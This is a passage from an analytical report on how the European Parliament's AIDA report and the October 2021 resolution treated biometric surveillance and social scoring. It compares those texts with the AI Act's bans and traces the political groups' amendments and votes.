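Supporters of a ban point to such errors and to the people they affect most. According to the October 2021 resolution, many identification systems disproportionately misidentify women, children, elderly people and members of ethnic minorities. The British test gives this argument some support. The software wrongly flagged Black people more often at a looser setting than the recommended one, but at the recommended setting the test found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. A rule that specifies the setting might therefore address part of the problem.

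One objection to constant identification, which better software cannot answer, is that it changes public life. People may avoid a protest, a mosque or a union meeting if they believe the police will know they were there, and a more accurate system gives them more reason to believe it. In the October 2021 resolution, members linked this objection to the criminal law principle that the authorities respond to offences and do not monitor everyone in case somebody commits one. The chilling effect is hard to measure because there is no record at the event of the people who stayed away.

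Opponents argue that a ban could stop the police from using a camera network to find an abducted child before the kidnapper leaves the city, or to spot a known terrorist on the way to an attack. The October 2021 resolution itself lists searches for suspects and the identification of trafficking victims among existing uses. An officer can also check an alert against the photograph before stopping anyone, which means many false alarms need not harm an innocent person.

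Much of the dispute is about whether exceptions to a ban would stay narrow. To find one missing child, the cameras have to scan every face in the crowd, and the police can search for somebody else the next day by changing the list of people to look for. Supporters of narrow exceptions rely on judges to control who goes on the list, while opponents doubt that this control will survive a government that wants to find its critics. The technology's errors and biases justify only a moratorium like the one in paragraph 27, which would end once the technology improved, so the case for a permanent ban depends on the argument about public life.

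### What the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act covers most of the October 2021 demands, usually in a narrower form.

| Practice | October 2021 resolution | AIDA report | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police identification of faces in public | Ban where it leads to mass surveillance; moratorium on identification, except of crime victims | No request | Ban on live use, with three exceptions; retrospective use high-risk |
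| Recognition by gait, voice and similar signals in public | Permanent ban | No request | Same rules as for faces |
| Private face databases | Ban on police use | No mention | Ban on building them by untargeted scraping |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | Opposition to police use | No mention | Ban if solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Citizen scoring | Support for a ban | "Not in line with European values" | Ban on scores that lead to certain unfair treatment |
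| Public money for mass-surveillance research | End to funding | Avoid funding | No rule |

The final AI Act's ban on social scoring covers private bodies as well as public authorities, as members of AIDA would have wished. Their report probably deserves little credit for this, because the EU's data-protection authorities had already asked for a ban on all social scoring in June 2021. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

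Suppose a city moves families down the queue for social housing because an AI score counts their traffic fines. The ban on social scoring probably applies, because the fines have nothing to do with housing. It probably doesn't apply to a bank that judges loan applicants by their repayment record, if the bank follows credit law. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* gives another prohibited case, a welfare agency that scores people using unrelated data such as their origin or race.

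The test is narrower than members' objection in paragraph 89 to "any form" of normative scoring. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) say that scoring can have benefits and help "to steer good behaviour", whereas members of AIDA saw that steering as a loss of autonomy.

The ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. Police may still use it, where strictly necessary, for three purposes:

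- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Springlex's *Annex II List of criminal offences referred to in Article 5(1)* (2024) reproduces the list of crimes, which includes terrorism and murder but also drug trafficking. Police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. They can use the exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it, so a country that passes no such law keeps a complete ban. Parliament voted for a full ban on live identification in June 2023 but gave it up in the negotiations, as Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* recounts.

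The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, give examples of what counts as remote identification. They include ceiling cameras that pick out faces in a metro station and body cameras with face recognition that film a demonstration indiscriminately. A ticket gate that passengers deliberately approach does not count, because they take an active part.

Retrospective identification remains lawful as a high-risk use. The Commission says live use needs stricter rules because it has immediate effects and leaves little chance to check or correct a match. That reasoning addresses mistakes, but protesters who fear being identified have little reason to care whether it happens the same day or a week later. The Act forbids untargeted retrospective searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, but this safeguard is one of the high-risk duties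 postponed until December 2027. Until then, people depend on data-protection and national law.

### Applying the bans

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. National authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which calls the supervision system "highly fragmented and decentralized". The maximum fines are the same as for nudification tools, but police forces may not have to pay them, because each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

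Police in Frankfurt began using live face recognition around the main railway station in July 2025. State law requires a judge's approval and allows police to use the technology to find missing people and victims and to counter terrorism. These rules follow the pattern of the exceptions in the EU's AI Act.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the police ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. The penalty for attending was a fine, so the offence falls far short of the four-year threshold. The police would therefore break the Act if they identified marchers live, but the prohibition would not cover identifying them afterwards from recordings.

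Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* explains that, in the Commission's view, identification stops being "real-time" once the person has probably left the place where the images were taken. Police who identify people at a long march by processing images within minutes would therefore still be doing so in real time.

The meaning of "publicly accessible" has also been unclear. It covers privately owned shopping centres, and *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, uses police cameras in one as an example. Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues (2024), a group of members of Parliament, asked the Commission how the term applies to schools, which paragraph 81 had also left open.

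Critics think the exceptions and definitions allow too much. AlgorithmWatch (2025), a campaign group, describes the practices in Article 5 as "(partially) prohibited". Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) argues that the Act does not effectively ban live identification and still allows its broad use. This seems right about identification as a whole, given how the Act treats recordings. For live use, much depends on how many governments follow Hesse, Frankfurt's state, and on how readily judges approve requests.

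### Selling surveillance abroad

In paragraph 89, members condemned EU companies that sell authoritarian regimes "biometric systems which would be illegal to use within the EU". The AI Act does not address these sales. Its ban on live identification applies to police use, and the European Commission confirms that placing such systems on the market remains legal. In June 2023 Parliament tried to extend the Act's prohibitions to companies in the Union that sell banned systems elsewhere, but the final text has no such rule.

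Members wrote that biometric recognition is "subject to the EU Export Control Regulation", which they had revised with the Council in 2021, and in paragraph 259 they asked for its swift implementation. They overstated the regulation's reach, because its special rules on cyber-surveillance apply to products "specially designed" for covert surveillance, and a visible camera with face recognition may not qualify. If a product does qualify but is not on the EU's control list, the exporter generally needs a licence only when the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for repression or serious human rights abuses. An exporter who discovers such a risk must report it, and the national authority then decides whether to require a licence.

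## Where did the political groups disagree?

Most political groups thought AI could damage democracy. They disagreed about how tightly to restrict the police and the platforms, and about how much weight a report on AI should give to Europe's economic position. Committee members settled or dropped most of these disputes before the final votes, so the results show little of the disagreement.

### Positions in June 2021

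The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘AI and the Future of Democracy’* (2021) includes comments from six groups on the April hearing. The EPP asked for "proportionate and human-centric" rules and for campaigns to tell the public about AI's advantages as well as its risks. The Socialists and Democrats (S&D) wanted the law to class AI meant for courts and democratic processes as high-risk. Renew Europe wanted clear rules to stop European governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass social scoring. The Greens also opposed these practices and added that Europe "must question the current business model of big tech platforms".

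Identity and Democracy (ID), a far-right group, wrote almost entirely about foreign governments. It acknowledged that the public usually worries more about falsehoods from domestic politicians and news media, but argued for more attention to foreign actors. The Left made the most far-reaching demand, a complete ban on "undemocratic biometric mass surveillance and facial recognition", and cited the support of 56 civil society organisations and 116 members of Parliament. The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a national-conservative group, contributed no statement.

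These statements are only one to three paragraphs long, and they do not fully predict the positions the groups later took. The S&D statement does not mention surveillance, but the group's negotiator later became one of the most prominent opponents of biometric recognition in public spaces.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

Voss presented his draft to the committee on 9 November 2021. He told members that without action "we run the risk that EU values will be marginalised", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft ‘Voss’ report presented to European Parliament*. The draft called the technology race "a fight for survival". Voss also backed police use of live facial recognition, less than a month after Parliament asked for tight limits on it.

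The European Parliament's edition of the draft differs from the final text on most of the subjects that concern democracy and rights:

| Subject | Voss's draft, November 2021 | Final text, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Many policymakers argue for "categorical bans" without enough analysis | Regulation needs "exhaustive analysis", but legislators should also heed the precautionary principle |
| Biometric data | Collection can be "highly appropriate and beneficial" | Collection could be "intrusive and damaging or beneficial" |
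| Citizen scoring | Objects to "unrestricted" scoring "on a large scale" by public authorities | Objects to "any form" by public authorities, and to private use |
| Surveillance at work | "Is concerned" | "Condemns"; "should not be allowed" |
| Police | Should make full use of AI, with live facial recognition "in select locations" | AI can help the police, subject to human oversight and means of redress |
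| Europe's position | Risks becoming a "digital colony of China, the US and other states" | Has fallen behind in a "global competition for tech leadership" |

The draft gave five examples of useful applications of biometrics, including identifying trafficking victims and punishing illegal parking, but no examples of harmful ones. Members deleted the list instead of balancing it with cases of abuse, which is why paragraph 87 is so vague.

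Parliament limits the length of such reports, so Voss put an unabridged version on his own website and planned to table the missing paragraphs as amendments. In this version, Parliament would have warned legislators of "grave consequences" if they limited the police's use of advanced technology, and would instead have asked them to treat police AI as high-risk, with safeguards.

The unabridged draft also called for a "limited revision" of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Voss wanted to replace or reinterpret several of its principles, including purpose limitation, which bars organisations from reusing data for an incompatible purpose, and data minimisation, which lets them collect only what they need. He proposed replacing minimisation with "data sovereignty", under which users would decide how others use their data. Purpose limitation and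 minimisation restrict the kind of profiling that members warn about in paragraph 90, so the dispute was partly about democracy, although Voss presented it as a problem for AI developers.

The best account of the bargaining is by the journalist Luca Bertuzzi. According to Bertuzzi (2022), in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, progressive groups objected that Voss's whole story was about international competition that Europe was losing. The "digital colony" warning disappeared in the redrafting, and members from the left to the centre insisted on removing the calls for GDPR reform. Voss kept his passages on the risk-based approach, on regulatory sandboxes and on AI for law enforcement, but "the thorny issue of facial recognition was kept out". (Bertuzzi describes the colony warning as being about China alone. The draft also named the United States, which would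 have sat awkwardly beside the final text's appeals for cooperation with democratic partners.)

Voss and the supporters of a ban on live facial recognition knew that they would fight over the question again in the AI Act, where the outcome would bind the police, so neither side had much reason to concede anything in a non-binding text. This helps to explain why the AIDA report contains neither Voss's support for the technology nor the ban that Parliament had backed in October. Bertuzzi does not report that the two sides explicitly agreed to drop one in exchange for the other. Some of Voss's colleagues had accused him of trying to link the report to the AI Act.

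### Who asked for which words

Members tabled more than 800 amendments to the draft. The European Parliament's *Amendements 556* (2021), the French edition of one batch, covers most of the passages on scoring and platforms. Some amendments match the wording of the final report very closely, but this doesn't prove that a phrase came from a particular amendment, since the groups negotiated compromises afterwards.

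The changes on citizen scoring came mainly from left-wing groups. The Greens deleted "unrestricted" and "on a large scale", and The Left deleted "unrestricted" and the limitation to public authorities. Two sets of S&D members proposed including private bodies, and one used the phrase about private companies or individuals that appears in paragraph 89. The mention of border control also matches an S&D amendment.

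Paragraph 89 condemns European firms that sell biometric systems to authoritarian regimes. Voss had only highlighted past cases. Evžen Tošenovský, a Czech member of the ECR, proposed the verb "condemns". Renew members wanted to express deep concern and asked for strict rules against such sales. Some S&D members asked for a ban, while another S&D amendment would have deleted the sentence. The final text includes the concern and the condemnation but not the ban.

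Paragraph 88, on mass surveillance, combines wording from the Greens and ID. The Greens wrote the opening expression of concern. ID members, including Jordan Bardella of France's National Rally, wrote most of the warning about automated information processing that follows, but the committee dropped their complaint about interference in the sovereignty of states. The European Parliament's amendments also show that Voss and 14 EPP colleagues tried to revise this part of his own draft by adding that independent bodies review the data collection of national authorities.

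The passages on platforms also came from different groups. Geert Bourgeois, the ECR's Belgian shadow rapporteur, proposed the sentence about the risks that profiling poses to democratic systems, and the demand in paragraph 91 for strong transparency obligations. S&D members proposed the references to an "imbalance of power" and "systemic risks" in paragraph 90. They also introduced foreign interference into paragraph 91, an emphasis that the far-right ID group had also asked for in June.

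Members seem to have found it easier to combine expressions of concern from opposite sides of the chamber than to agree on specific measures. Several concrete proposals are missing from the final passages:

- S&D members wanted Parliament to consider a total ban on deepfake technology in political advertising and communication, and to require providers to label deepfakes.
- The Greens wanted to prohibit courts from using AI to make or propose decisions.
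- The Left wanted Parliament to state that some EU countries were already ranking their own citizens, for example by their job prospects or by the likelihood that they had committed benefit fraud.

The last of these would have most changed how the report describes social scoring. The description of fraud detection fits SyRI, a Dutch system that was used mainly in poor neighbourhoods until a court stopped it in 2020. In his draft, Voss had at least acknowledged documented cases of "serious wrongdoing within the EU". In paragraphs 88 and 89 of the final text, members name only authoritarian regimes as governments that misuse AI against their citizens.

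Benifei and other S&D members also tried to fill the gap in the report's treatment of harms to democracy. They pointed out that an AI application might make each user slightly less inclined to vote. The effect on any one person could be too small to violate that person's rights, but the combined effect could change an election result. This argument is better than anything on the subject in the adopted chapter, and it conflicts with paragraph 134's narrow test of harm.

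### The votes on the whole text

The EPP Group's brochure reprints the committee's roll call of 22 March 2022, and the European Parliament's roll call of 3 May gives the plenary result:

| Group | Committee | Plenary: for | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 9 for | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D | 6 for | 132 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew Europe | 5 for | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| Greens | 3 for | 63 | 0 | 2 |
| ID | 3 abstained | 22 | 2 | 34 |
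| ECR | 3 abstained | 3 | 0 | 51 |
| The Left | 2 against | 0 | 26 | 8 |
| Members without a group | 2 for | 25 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total** | **25 for, 2 against, 6 abstained** | **495** | **34** | **102** |

The ECR thought the report put too little emphasis on competitiveness. In a statement that IEU Monitoring (2022) reproduces, Bourgeois called the report a missed opportunity whose message had been lost in compromises that reflected "the left's allergy to everything that underlines how important competitiveness is". His complaint was about the report as a whole, and the democracy chapter contains some of his own wording.

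The Left's amendments suggest that it voted against the report because the final text supports police use of AI with safeguards. The group had wanted Parliament to declare that AI used for surveillance runs counter to fundamental rights. The ECR also withheld its support, but for nearly opposite reasons.

ID split in the plenary. The national totals suggest that most of its French members voted in favour and most of its Italian members abstained. Bardella, Anderson and Basso (2022) had tabled seven plenary amendments for the group. One would have restored the warning about mass surveillance and national sovereignty, and another would have stated that AI used to filter online content must never restrict freedom of expression. The numbering and wording of the adopted resolution indicate that both failed. The filtering amendment would have added little, because paragraph 92 already demanded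 "full respect for freedom of expression". Others concerned deepfakes, data, digital public services and military AI.

The four groups that almost unanimously supported the report still disagreed about biometrics. On the day of the plenary vote, Benifei said that surveillance of workers and biometric recognition in public spaces were contrary to European values, and that the S&D would "continue to fight so that they are not allowed in Europe" (IEU Monitoring, 2022). He and Voss could both vote for the resolution because it took no position on face recognition in public. Because there was a single vote on the whole text, members who cared mainly about research funding or health data also had to accept or reject everything else.

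### The sharper votes on biometric surveillance

Parliament voted more directly on biometric mass surveillance in October 2021, when opponents of a ban tried to delete the demand for one from its resolution on AI in criminal law. They reportedly lost by 403 votes to 259. The resolution then passed by 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, a much narrower margin than the AIDA report's.

The vote did not divide simply between left and right. S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left had about 357 members in total in May 2022. Even if all of them voted to keep the ban, around 46 votes to keep it must have come from the EPP, the ECR, ID or members without a group. The 259 votes for deletion also exceeded the EPP's entire membership by about 80. ID's amendments to the AIDA report suggest one explanation, which is that some far-right members also distrust state surveillance.

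In June 2023, when Parliament settled its position on the AI Act, the EPP proposed exceptions to a full ban on live biometric identification. The exceptions were similar to some of those now in the Act, but Parliament rejected them. Many EPP members still voted for the whole position, including the ban, and Parliament adopted it by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. As with the AIDA report, the final vote did not show this disagreement.

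The EPP lost both votes but got much of what it wanted in the law. National governments insisted on exceptions, and Parliament's negotiators, led by Benifei and Tudorache, accepted them in exchange for safeguards. Parliament approved the final Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. In the EPP Group's brochure, published the same month, Voss and Eva Maydell wrote that Europe must avoid the social scoring and mass surveillance of authoritarian states "at all costs". That wording is firmer than Voss's draft, which had objected only to "unrestricted" scoring, but compatible with targeted live identification.

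ID dissolved after the June 2024 elections, and most of its larger parties joined a new group, Patriots for Europe. The EPP can now form a majority with the groups to its right, as it did in November 2025 to weaken rules on companies' sustainability reporting. A vote like the one in October 2021 could therefore have the opposite result, although the EPP could not count on every far-right member to support more surveillance.

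Data protection policy has shifted more visibly. In 2022 Voss's colleagues refused even to recommend reforming the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending it, partly to make it easier for companies to develop AI with personal data. The details differ from Voss's plan, but reforming the regulation had become Commission policy.
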